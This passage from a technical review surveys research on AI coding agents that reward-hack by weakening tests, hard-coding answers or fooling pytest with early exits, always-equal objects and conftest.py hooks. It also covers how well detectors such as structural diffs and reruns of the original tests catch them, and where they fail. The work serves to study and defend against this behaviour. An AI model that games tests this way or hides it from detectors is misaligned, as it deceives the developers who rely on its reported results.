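| **Unusually high score** | 2 | 1 |
| **No unusually high score** | 2 | unknown |

If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the empty cell, which is the number of cases both missed, can be estimated. The model flagged two of the three high-scoring cases, so it should also have flagged about two-thirds of the others. It flagged two of those, which suggests there were three and both methods missed one. With so few cases this is only a rough guess, and it is probably too low because subtle hacks that don't raise the score are hard to find with either method. METR also concluded that its count might be a significant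 underestimate.

The count also depends on what qualifies as reward hacking. In many runs of the programming contest task, the agent assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them. METR decided to count these runs, although no answers were stored.

Even a complete count would apply only to the tasks that METR used. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of HCAST runs, but in every run of one RE-Bench task. Overall, the behaviour was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because the agent could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary software work, even though a developer's agent can usually read the project's tests too.

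Recent system cards contain more numbers, but they don't count test edits separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the rate of successful cheating during training, on a large group of coding tasks, was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of runs on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models. The classifier is meant to detect attempts to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task, which does not describe an agent loosening an assertion in the project's own test file.

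OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. It does not give a rate for either model. The category is much broader than test edits, so Astra could have improved overall while weakening tests as often as Sol.

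## Controlled experiments on when agents edit tests

Reported cases don't show how often agents edit tests, so researchers have also run experiments with deliberately wrong tests. If a test contradicts the written task, a correct program fails it, and an agent that passes must have departed from the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a benchmark built on this idea, and several later studies reuse it.

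### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues started from the software issues in SWE-bench Verified and the programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench, another benchmark. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in two ways. A one-off alteration changes what a single test expects. In the cart test, 19.99 might become 20.00 while the written task still asks for exact totals. A conflicting alteration keeps the original assertion and adds one that contradicts it:

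```python
def test_total(cart):
    assert cart.total() == Decimal("19.99")
    assert cart.total() == Decimal("20.00")
```

A language model can get such an alteration wrong, so Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test on the project's real fix and on the unfixed program. They dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and the final set has 349 tasks in each version. They did not check the 103 contest problems because those had no standard solutions.

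The agents could read and edit the tests, and after a failed submission they learned which tests had failed and could try again. Their instructions forbade editing the tests and told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Even so, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. On the contest problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

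Zhong and colleagues found that the easier an original SWE-bench task was, the more often agents cheated on its impossible version. Perhaps this is because an agent has to understand a codebase fairly well before it can cheat in it.

These scores are from 2025. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports an 81% cheating rate on SWE-bench for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Prompts and agent software affect these rates a lot, so this is weak evidence that cheating has increased since GPT-5, but at least one newer model clearly still cheats.

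### Four ways to pass an impossible test

Zhong and colleagues found four strategies in the successful runs. Applied to the cart, they would look like this:

| Strategy | What the agent would do to the cart | Visible in a diff of the test files? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | Delete or change one of the assertions | Yes |
| Overload comparison | Return a total that equals every number | No |
| Record state | Return 19.99 on the first call and 20.00 on the second | No |
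| Special-case the test | Recognise the test's book and mug, and return what the test expects | No |

Claude Opus 4 sorted the successful runs on conflicting SWE-bench tasks by strategy. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful runs. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four strategies in more than 14% of theirs. If each run counts under one strategy, GPT-5 cheated without editing the tests in more than 42% of its successful runs, and a check limited to test files would have missed those runs. The check would have missed an even larger share for OpenAI's models on the one-off tasks, where they mostly special-cased the test.

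An agent's edit can correct a test. In one example, an altered test from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, required a copied object to refer to a different class from the original, when both should refer to the same class. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed `is not` to `is` in the assertion and added a comment explaining why. The edited test is correct and is presumably what the project's developers originally wrote. Sonnet 3.7 still broke an explicit instruction, and it should have stopped and reported the problem. But a structural diff would show only an inverted comparison, which would be a serious warning sign in almost any other test.

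The conflicting tasks also pose a problem for the set definition of weakening. Deleting either assertion from the cart test above allows programs that used to fail to pass, so both deletions weaken the test under this definition, even though one of them repairs it.

### Instructions, access and a way out

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. All four forbade editing the tests. The loosest also asked the agent to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed and not to shape its code around the tests. Replacing a loose prompt with the strictest one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% and o3's from above 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, a strict prompt helped much less, cutting GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Instructions alone are therefore unlikely to reduce cheating as much in a real codebase as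 they did on the contest problems.

When the agents could not see the tests, almost none passed an impossible task, but they also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored their performance on the original tasks. It helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, whose main strategy was editing tests, but it did not prevent the other three strategies. Neither measure suits projects where agents are expected to write and update tests, which is where a diff is most useful.

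Allowing several submissions raised the models' average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%, and their average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. The increase in cheating fits Anthropic's observation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet edited tests mostly after many failures.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents end a run by submitting a set phrase to request human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the cheating therefore seems to depend on agents having no accepted way to leave a task unfinished.

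### Whether a correct program excuses the edit

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tested this kind of exit on problems that were defective by accident. It used nine contest problems from the benchmark in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The problems' checkers reject some valid answers or rely on wrong reference data. Eight models from 2026 attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, for 360 runs per condition.

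In one condition, the agents had a tool for reporting a suspected defect to a human reviewer. In another, they had a written policy that prohibited editing tests and hard-coding answers. A third condition combined the two. A fourth only added a short instruction against reward hacking to the prompt, and the baseline had none of these.

The experiment uses an act-based definition of reward hacking. A run counts if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed a test file, even if its program was correct. An outcome-based definition would excuse an edit when the program turned out to be right. Independent checks of the programs make it possible to compare the two. In the table, the outcome-based column leaves out every edit that came with a correct program and keeps the unclear cases:

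| Condition | Hard-coded answers | Test edits | Edits with a correct program | Act-based rate | Outcome-based rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 35 | 30 | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| Short instruction | 17 | 44 | 33 | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| Reporting tool | 32 | 22 | 16 | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 18 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Tool and policy | 4 | 15 | 6 | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The combination did best under both definitions and had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved. The reporting tool looks slightly better than the short instruction if every edit counts, but worse if edits are excluded when the program is correct.

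The short instruction also reduced hard-coding from 50 runs to 17, but test edits rose from 35 to 44. Its wording may explain the difference, because it defined reward hacking as getting a passing score without a correct, general solution. An agent that had solved the problem could therefore edit a faulty checker without breaking the rule as written. Test edits fell to 23 under the longer policy, which named them explicitly.

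There are good arguments for the act-based definition. A program can check whether a test was edited, while correctness depends on who writes the validator. The definition also matches the policy, which prohibits the edit whatever its result. And the edited test stays in the project after the run, so if it now accepts wrong answers, it can miss later bugs even if the current program is correct. The experiment didn't record how many of the 95 edits in the four main conditions had this effect, because its audit covered the programs, not the edited tests.

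However, 70 of those 95 edits came with a correct program, and only 10 were confirmed cases of an edited test passing an incorrect one. A developer who took every edit warning as a sign of a broken program would usually be wrong. A structural diff is act-based because it shows the edit but not whether the program is correct. Its warnings should therefore report only that a test has changed, and someone who has looked at the task should judge whether the agent cheated.

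Someone needs to check for these edits, because the agents disclosed them in their submitted answers in only 3 of the 95 runs. But when the agents used the reporting tool, 153 of their 154 reports correctly identified the defect.

The study's rates are less reliable than its comparisons. The baseline rate varied between 2.5% and 77.5% across the nine problems, so a different set of problems could have given very different totals. Two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits. OpenAI's three models made only one, but they ran without a text-editing tool and would have had to edit files through the shell or Python. The instructions for the reporting tool also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, and that sentence may account for some of the tool's effect.

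Other evaluators also define cheating by what the model does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. Such a definition is hard to apply to ordinary projects, which often have no such rules.

### Checking the task before blaming the agent

If a test was wrong before the agent edited it, a warning about the edit should prompt a discussion of the test. Biyani and Dvijotham's tool, SpecGuard, looks for conflicts between tests and intended behaviour before an agent starts work. One language model reads the task description and the code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the two. Lean then checks whether the specification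 fails a test.

In symbols, a certificate from SpecGuard establishes that

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no implementation f satisfies both the specification and the tests. One SWE-bench task, for example, asks Django, a web framework, to print years with four digits. An altered test expects `001` for the year 1. The Lean specification returns `0001`, so no program that follows it can pass.

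The proof covers only the two translations, so if a model misinterprets the task, Lean can prove a conflict that doesn't exist. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 certificates by hand and judged 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious.

They ran SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks with one-off alterations, and on the unaltered originals to measure false alarms. They compared it with a model that simply read the code and tests and gave a verdict, taking the majority of five attempts. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

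| Result | SpecGuard | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict found, with a Lean proof | 51.1% | none |
| Conflicting task declared sound | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| False alarm on an unaltered task | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With Claude Fable 5, SpecGuard found 72.8% of the conflicts. Its main advantage is that it rarely declares a bad task sound, because it can call the task inconclusive instead. Holding back the inconclusive tasks along with the ones it flags would stop about 92% of the conflicting tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

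False alarms are a bigger problem when conflicts are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tasks have a conflicting test. At the rates in the table, SpecGuard would find 57 of them and raise about 594 false alarms, so about one warning in eleven would be right. SpecGuard might work better after a structural diff. A project could run it only when an agent has changed what a test requires, and apply it to the old version of the test, since wrong tests are probably more common among those tests.

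Natural conflicts also seem harder to certify than artificial ones. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 natural conflicts from recent GitHub projects. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine of them, with a proof for eight, and was inconclusive on twelve. It wrongly found no conflict in the remaining one.

Their analysis also gives reason to doubt that every pass on an altered test is a cheat. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered assertion tests behaviour that the task description never mentions. Some of these assertions are still plainly wrong, such as one that expects the wrong product of two matrices. But where the behaviour is a matter of choice, an agent could reasonably treat the test as part of the specification and write code to satisfy it.

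### Agents that see other agents' work

In the Harvard Business School preprint *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads when agents work in teams and read one another's code, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The tasks were contest problems from ImpossibleBench whose tests contained one wrong expected value or, for some tasks in one experiment, a contradictory test. The instructions prohibited editing tests and special-casing their inputs, and told agents to write "ABORT" if they could not complete a task honestly.

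Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the wrong one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

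That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, since some problems may tempt more agents to cheat, which also leaves more cheats for agents to see. In other experiments, Vaid wrote the shared file in advance and varied one feature at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat still raised the rate sharply, from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra.

The baseline rate of cheating was high largely because the instructions included a sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Among agents that had no teammates' work to look at, 30 of 68 cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 cheated without it. Many real projects have an equivalent rule, since their automated builds accept any code that passes the tests.

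Rejecting a cheat reduced copying, but many agents still cheated. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission and that the code shows them a method that passes. Both explanations are probably true, because the label changes the rate of copying a great deal, but many agents copy even a rejected cheat.

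Warnings from an honest teammate worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the file. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the whole pattern and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid counts special cases in the program and edits to the test file together, so the 94% does not measure test editing alone. The results still help in deciding when to run a check. If agents learn from code a project has already accepted, a warning about a weakened test is more useful before the patch is merged than after. Some agents may still copy a rejected patch if it stays where they can read it, and Vaid does not establish whether removing it would prevent this.

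### Current rates

The most recent comparison across many models is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI safety startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

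The tracker covers much more than test edits, so a model could have a high rate and never touch a test file.

Another new measure, CheatBench from the Center for AI Safety, counts shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports an 11% probability of cheating for Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model, and 78% for Grok. Opus 5.5's rate is therefore 0% according to Vaid, 4.1% according to Gray Swan and 11% according to the Center for AI Safety. All three agree that it cheats relatively little, but a developer could not tell from these figures how many of the model's patches weaken a test.

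### From impossible tasks to ordinary work

Impossible tasks are best for comparing conditions. Researchers can change one sentence of a prompt or make a file read-only and then count the passes, usually without guessing what an agent intended. The count leaves out failed attempts, such as when an agent edits one test but still fails another.

Turning these results into a rate for ordinary work requires a number that none of the experiments supplies. Let q be the share of tasks whose tests reject a correct program, c the rate of cheating on those tasks, and s the rate on all others. The overall rate is

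q × c + (1 − q) × s.

If q is 2%, c is 50% and s is 0.1%, the overall rate is about 1.1%, and almost all of it comes from the faulty tests. ImpossibleBench estimates c for particular models and prompts. The escalation-channel study suggests that s is small, because its agents almost never cheated on nine control problems with sound checkers. But those were self-contained contest problems, and on ordinary tasks an agent can also have an incentive to cheat when the tests are right but the honest solution is long. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers this case with tasks that offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation.

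Nobody seems to have measured q. Biyani and Dvijotham found 22 real conflicts, so q isn't zero. But they found them by searching for complaints about wrong tests, so their count can't be used to estimate the share of all tasks that have such conflicts.

Impossible tasks are also of very little use for measuring false alarms, because their instructions prohibit every test edit. To measure a detector's precision, researchers need examples of legitimate edits as well as harmful ones.

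## Trials of detectors against known cases

To evaluate a detector, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the agent cheated. They also need a baseline, and the obvious one is to flag every run in which the agent edited a test file. A structural diff takes more work than this flag, which needs only a few lines of code, and it can pair the wrong nodes. It is therefore worth using only if it catches cheating that the flag misses or raises fewer false alarms.

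### What structure adds to the edit flag

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a structural diff on agents' test edits. Its program compares the syntax trees of the original and final test files, without using GumTree, and assigns the change to one of seven categories. These include formatting changes, edits that leave the test cases as strict as before, and edits that weaken them.

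Jiang and colleagues gave programming contest problems to an agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary. In one version the agent could edit both its program and the test script, and in the other the script was read-only. The researchers tested the detectors on 40,552 runs, using problems left out of the detectors' training data. When the agent could edit the tests, it took a shortcut in 16.3% of runs, and 98.2% of those shortcuts changed the test script.

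They measured each detector by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen shortcut a higher score than a randomly chosen other run, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(shortcut scores higher) + ½ × P(tie).

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Jiang and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a detector could not score well just by learning which problems were tempting.

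The edit flag catches about 98% of shortcuts and had an AUC of 0.92. For a binary flag, the AUC is the average of the share of shortcuts it catches and the share of other runs it correctly leaves unflagged. The second share must therefore be about 86%, which means the edit flag wrongly flags roughly one in seven of the other runs.

| Detector | Editable tests, all runs | Editable tests, passing runs | Read-only tests, all runs |
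|---|---|---|---|
| Edit flag | 0.920 | 0.884 | 0.500 |
| Tree comparison | 0.988 | 0.892 | 0.500 |
| Features of the program | 0.614 | 0.628 | 0.978 |
| Tree comparison and program features | 0.991 | 0.969 | 0.973 |

Across all runs with editable tests, the tree comparison avoids most of the edit flag's errors. But its advantage nearly disappears among runs that passed the tests. These runs matter most to a developer because an automated build would stop the others. The comparison on passing runs uses only 17 problems, and the 95% intervals (0.78 to 0.97 for the edit flag and 0.78 to 1.00 for the tree comparison) are too wide to show whether the tree comparison is usefully better.

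With read-only tests, every run has the same unchanged test file. All runs tie, and both detectors score exactly 0.5.

### How far to trust the labels

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, labelled which runs contained a shortcut. Its input included the category from the tree comparison, which probably favours the tree comparison over the edit flag. A second model agreed with 95.9% of the labels in an earlier set of runs, but it followed the same procedure, so its agreement doesn't remove this problem.

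As a better check, a person labelled 305 runs without seeing GPT-5.4's answers. The person agreed with 97.0% of the final labels, and with 93.3% of the 60 test-tampering labels. In five of the nine disagreements, the agent had broken a test script or given it new expected outputs, and the person did not count this as a shortcut. People can disagree about these edits even when they can see exactly what changed.

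The original labels also missed some of the crudest cases because Jiang and colleagues had at first skipped runs whose program was shorter than 20 characters. In a random sample of 1,000 unjudged runs, they found 104 shortcuts, and in 99 of these the agent had emptied or gutted the test script and submitted no program. Correcting this added 861 of the 2,478 shortcuts in the final test data with editable tests, so about a third of these shortcuts are obvious without a syntax tree.

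The tree comparison also used information that a real project would lack about which expected values were wrong. Jiang and colleagues had planted wrong values in some tests, and several of the detector's 15 features count what the agent did to the planted cases and to the official ones.

The result also held when Jiang and colleagues repeated the editable version with another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The edit flag scored 0.942. The tree and program features together scored 0.995, better than the 0.987 of their main detector, which adds readings of the model's internal states. Nearly all of Llama's shortcuts were test edits, which static features detect well.

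A detector also needs failed attempts among its training examples of shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues trained another version of the static detector only on shortcuts that had passed the tests, with failed attempts labelled as honest. Its AUC for finding all attempts was 0.246, so it usually gave a shortcut a lower score than an honest run. An agent that deletes one failing test while another still fails has taken the same kind of shortcut as an agent whose deletion makes the tests pass, but a detector trained only on successes learns to classify the failed attempt as honest.

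### Shortcuts in the program

A diff of the test files misses an agent that hard-codes the expected answers. Jiang and colleagues' detector checks the program itself for hard-coding, using seven features. These include the share of the tests' inputs and expected outputs that appear as constants in the code, whether the program reads its input, and how many comparisons and branches use fixed values.

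With read-only tests, this detector had an AUC of 0.978, so shared constants can be strong evidence. But it flagged about 7% of honest runs in the main test data, and 17% of honest passing runs from agents that had further training. The false alarm rate could be even higher in ordinary software.

The cases were also easy to detect. The read-only prompt told the agent that it could recognise the example inputs and print their answers, and 93% of its cheating programs mentioned the shortcut in a comment. Without this permission, the rate of shortcuts fell from 22% to 0.9%. Removing "by any means necessary" from the editable prompt, however, left the rate of test editing about the same, at 19.5%, so the opportunity to edit the tests seems to have been enough for the agent to do it.

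Some detectors stop working once an agent trains against them. Jiang and colleagues penalised Qwen3-8B whenever a detector based on word frequencies gave its code a high score. The agent largely stopped writing comments, and the detector then missed 339 of 344 shortcuts. The static detector kept working for the 240 training steps they tried. But the tests were read-only during training, so it is still unknown whether an agent could learn to weaken tests in ways that a tree comparison would miss.

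### Edits without cheating, and cheating without edits

An edit to the tests can also be harmless, as the EvilGenie benchmark shows. Gabor and colleagues gave 154 hard contest problems to three coding agents from 2025: Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents could edit the test script and the file of test cases. Nine of the problems had defective tests.

Gabor and colleagues compared three automatic methods. One flagged any edit to the test files. Another flagged programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one of up to ten held-out tests. In the third, an LLM judge read the problem and the submitted program. People then reviewed the flagged cases, 27 in all. Converting the published percentages into runs gives these results:

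| Method | Reward hacks caught | Other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Edit flag | 1 of 14 | 5 deleted test scripts |
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 honest programs and 3 partial solutions |
| GPT-5 as judge (Codex and Claude Code only) | 10 of 12 | 3 |

The edit flag did badly because these agents rarely edited tests. Thirteen of the fourteen reward hacks were hard-coded answers. In the other, Gemini changed the test script to fix what it treated as an input-handling error, and also removed the time limit. Gemini's program was correct and also passed the original script.

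Gemini also deleted the test script in five runs, each time after its program had passed. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up test files it had written itself, and they don't count these deletions as reward hacking. A structural diff would do no better than the edit flag here, because a deleted file looks the same whether the agent was hiding a failure or tidying up. A log of the commands would show that the tests had already passed.

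The held-out tests caught half of the reward hacks. They also flagged four honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case, each of which failed only one held-out test. The method misses agents that cheat incompetently. Claude sometimes hard-coded so few answers that its program failed the visible tests too, which looks like an ordinary failure.

The GPT-5 judge did best, but it had no access to the tests, so it could not have detected a weakened one. Both of its misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case. The agent had fitted its program to the test's wrong answer, which looked like an honest mistake to a judge without the test.

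In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B judged an agent's work from the original test script and the agent's final files. It recognised hard-coded answers almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995, but scored only 0.672 when the agent could edit the tests, even though it had the original script. A larger model would probably do better, but a tree comparison could help any judge by listing the changed assertions.

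These catch rates are probably too high. People reviewed what the methods flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a reward hack that every method missed would not appear in the totals. The 14 cases are also too few to compare the methods precisely.

### Separating evidence from reasons to look

*FrogNano* reports a larger trial, checking for reward hacking in its agent's work on real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Simple rules first select suspicious runs, and LLM judges then read the details.

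*FrogNano* separates final signals, which can support a verdict of reward hacking, from signals that only select a run for review. Final signals include weakening an existing test, adding a skip marker to one, and submitting a patch that changes only tests, though the last usually has no effect on the score. Editing a file that the benchmark's hidden tests also change only selects a run for review, because agents often have to add a regression test there or adapt one to a new interface. Reading the Git history is also only grounds for review, because programmers often do it to find out when a bug appeared.

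A patch can weaken a test without being able to raise the score, so *FrogNano* records the weakening and its effect separately. Whether an edit to the syntax tree is harmless or dangerous depends on which file it changes. Before grading, the benchmark restores every test file that its hidden tests cover, so loosening an assertion in one of these files counts as an attempt without an effect. A loosened assertion in any other test file survives grading and could hide a failure.

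The rules selected 546 of 2,499 runs, and the judges confirmed 31 of these (5.7%) as reward hacking. Elsewhere, *FrogNano* gives confirmed rates of 2.5% and 3.07% of all runs, which would mean more than 31 cases, but by any of these figures most of the selected runs were not reward hacking. The most common kind of reward hacking was weakening a test that the benchmark restores.

A precision of 5.7% is acceptable for a tool that selects runs for a judge to read, but it would be far too low for one that blocks patches. In many of the selected runs, the agent had only searched the Git history or downloaded something, so the figure doesn't measure the precision of a test-edit rule. The rules' recall is unknown because the judges read only the runs that the rules selected.

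*FrogNano* also excludes test updates that match the behaviour of the correct fix. The judges can apply this exception because they see the benchmark's reference solution, but a developer reviewing a new patch has no reference solution to check against.

### Confirming a known trick by running the code

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a much stricter standard. They looked for three ways to fool pytest: ending the process early with status zero, returning an object that equals everything, and adding a `conftest.py` whose hooks report failures as passes. They confirm a reward hack only if three conditions hold:

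D(s) ≠ ∅ and E_ordinary(s) = 1 and E_strict(s) = 0.

Here s is the submission, and D(s) is the set of known tricks that a static detector finds in its code. E_ordinary is 1 if the submission passes under pytest, and E_strict is 1 if it passes a separate evaluator that doesn't use pytest. The strict evaluator calls the function in an isolated process and compares its output with the expected text, so none of the three tricks can work.

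Any one of these conditions would be misleading on its own. A static detector can find `os._exit(0)` in code that never runs, or in a correct program that would have passed anyway. A program may pass the ordinary tests because it works. A program that fails the strict tests is usually wrong, and even one that passes the ordinary tests could fail the strict ones for an unrelated reason, such as how it formats its output. When all three conditions hold, the trick is the most likely explanation for the pass.

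Hu and colleagues checked 400 confirmed cases by hand, half of them early exits and half `conftest.py` hooks. All 400 were real, so the true error rate for such cases is probably below 1%. They report no similar check of the submissions that the criterion cleared, so its recall is unknown. It misses some cheating. In the same study, some models hard-coded the test answers, which is not one of the three tricks. Those programs also pass the strict evaluator, because it uses the same inputs as the ordinary one.

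The criterion also ignores failed attempts, although Jiang and colleagues show that a trained detector should learn from them. It suits a study that must count successful hacks without false alarms, but a developer would want a warning about a new hook in `conftest.py` even if the tests still failed.

Hu and colleagues used it to measure whether agents copy these tricks from one another. They trained two small models until they often cheated, then showed their accepted code to other models as examples for new problems. With ten examples from a model that mainly used `conftest.py` hooks, Claude Opus 4.7 produced a confirmed hack in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Early exits spread less, reaching 18.6% for Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is because a hook looks like reusable test infrastructure, while a bare exit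 call has no apparent connection to the problem. Human reviewers may also mistake hooks for infrastructure, which is a good reason to always report changes to `conftest.py`.

GPT-5.5's low hack rate rose once it received error messages. It went on to produce a confirmed hack in 24.9% of the runs in which its first submission had failed.

Their model of this spread gives a rough idea of how good a detector has to be. When hacks are rare, each round of copying multiplies their share of the accepted code by

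R = k × θ / u,

where k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the probability that it produces a hack when exactly one example is a hack, and u is its success rate when none are. If k is 5, θ is 0.24 and u is 0.4, then R is 3, and hacks triple each round. Suppose a detector removes a share d of them before other agents can read them. The factor becomes (1 − d) × R, so hacks die out if d is greater than 1 − 1/R, which is two-thirds in this example. An imperfect detector could therefore stop the spread, if it runs before the code is shared.

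### Agents that inspect other agents' work

Another agent can act as the detector. Hu and colleagues had separate models accept or reject each submission, and these reviewers blocked most hacks. Most of the reviewers let more hacks through when told the submission had passed the ordinary tests, so a reviewer looking for weakened tests should probably not see the results of those tests first. The reviewers that accepted almost no hacks also rejected some real solutions.

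*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents check work they inherit. In one part of its benchmark, an agent takes over from a weaker model that has cheated on the tests or written a false record. To do well, the agent has to check the work, repair it and tell the team, without making false claims of its own. Wu and colleagues score each model only on tasks it can solve alone.

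The average pass rate of five leading models fell from 97% to 81% when the previous model had cheated. Gemini 4 Argon scored 98%, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 64%. Models that rarely cheat do not necessarily handle other models' cheating well. Grok 4.7 scored 86%, although it cheated far more often than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's tracker.

An agent that noticed a deleted test and restored it without telling anyone could still fail, so these scores aren't detection rates. But they suggest that a project shouldn't rely on the next agent to find and report a weakened test, especially when a simple program can list the changes.

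### Running the original tests on the new program

A project can avoid much of this guesswork by running the tests from before the patch on the agent's program. If the program passes the new tests but fails the old ones, it passed only because the agent edited the tests. The tool doesn't need to recognise how the agent changed them, whether by deleting an assertion, skipping a test, changing a fixture or hiding the edit in a helper.

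The restoration has to include fixtures and runner configuration as well as test files. It also has to remove new configuration files, since restoring old files leaves a newly added `conftest.py` in place. *FrogNano* has a separate category for unprotected tests because SWE-bench restores only some test files.

Applied to the cart, the two checks fail in different places:

| Patch | Tree rule | Original test on the new program |
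|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rounding bug and loosens the assertion | Warns | Fails |
| Fixes the bug and loosens the assertion | Warns | Passes |
| Rounds prices because the shop now wants this, and updates the total | Marks for review | Fails |
| Renames `total()` and updates the test | May mark for review | Fails with an error |
| Returns 19.99 only for the test's two prices | No warning | Passes |

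When the program is correct but the agent has loosened the test, running the old test shows that the edit was unnecessary. The project can then keep the old test and accept the repair without deciding what the agent intended. Gemini's edit in EvilGenie and many of the edits in the escalation-channel experiment were of this kind. If the project relied on the old test's result but kept the loosened test, that test could miss a later bug.

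The detection method is unreliable when the requirement has changed. If the shop decides to charge round prices, the correct program returns 20.00 and fails the old test, just as the rounding bug did. Renaming a method also makes the old test fail, because the test still calls the old name. An old test can also have been wrong from the start, like the altered tests in ImpossibleBench. In all these cases, the failure shows that the old and new tests give different results for the program, but not which test is right.

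Benchmarks such as SWE-bench list in advance which tests should start passing after a correct fix and which should keep passing. An ordinary project has no such list for a new patch. Its developers can assume that any test that passed before should still pass, but this assumption fails whenever they change behaviour on purpose.

A structural diff is most useful for old tests that now fail. It can show a reviewer that one test failed because a method was renamed, while another had its expected total changed. The reviewer still has to find out whether anyone asked for the new total, but has far fewer edits to read.

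Neither check catches the program that special-cases the test's two prices, because that program also passes the old test. The project still needs held-out tests for such cases. It also needs a separate process, like the one Hu and colleagues used, for objects that compare equal to everything.

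## Test changes observed in real pull requests

Most of the detector trials used contest problems or benchmark issues, where agents rarely had a good reason to change an existing test. In a working project, many test edits are legitimate because requirements change and developers rename things. A rule that warns about weakened tests has to handle all of these edits.

*Testing with Coding Agents*, by Roberto Milanese and colleagues, is the largest study of such edits. It covers 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Coding agents had left traces in 18,375 of them, such as a branch name starting with `codex/` or a commit that lists an agent as co-author. The other 95,759 had none, so Milanese and colleagues treat them as mainly the work of people.

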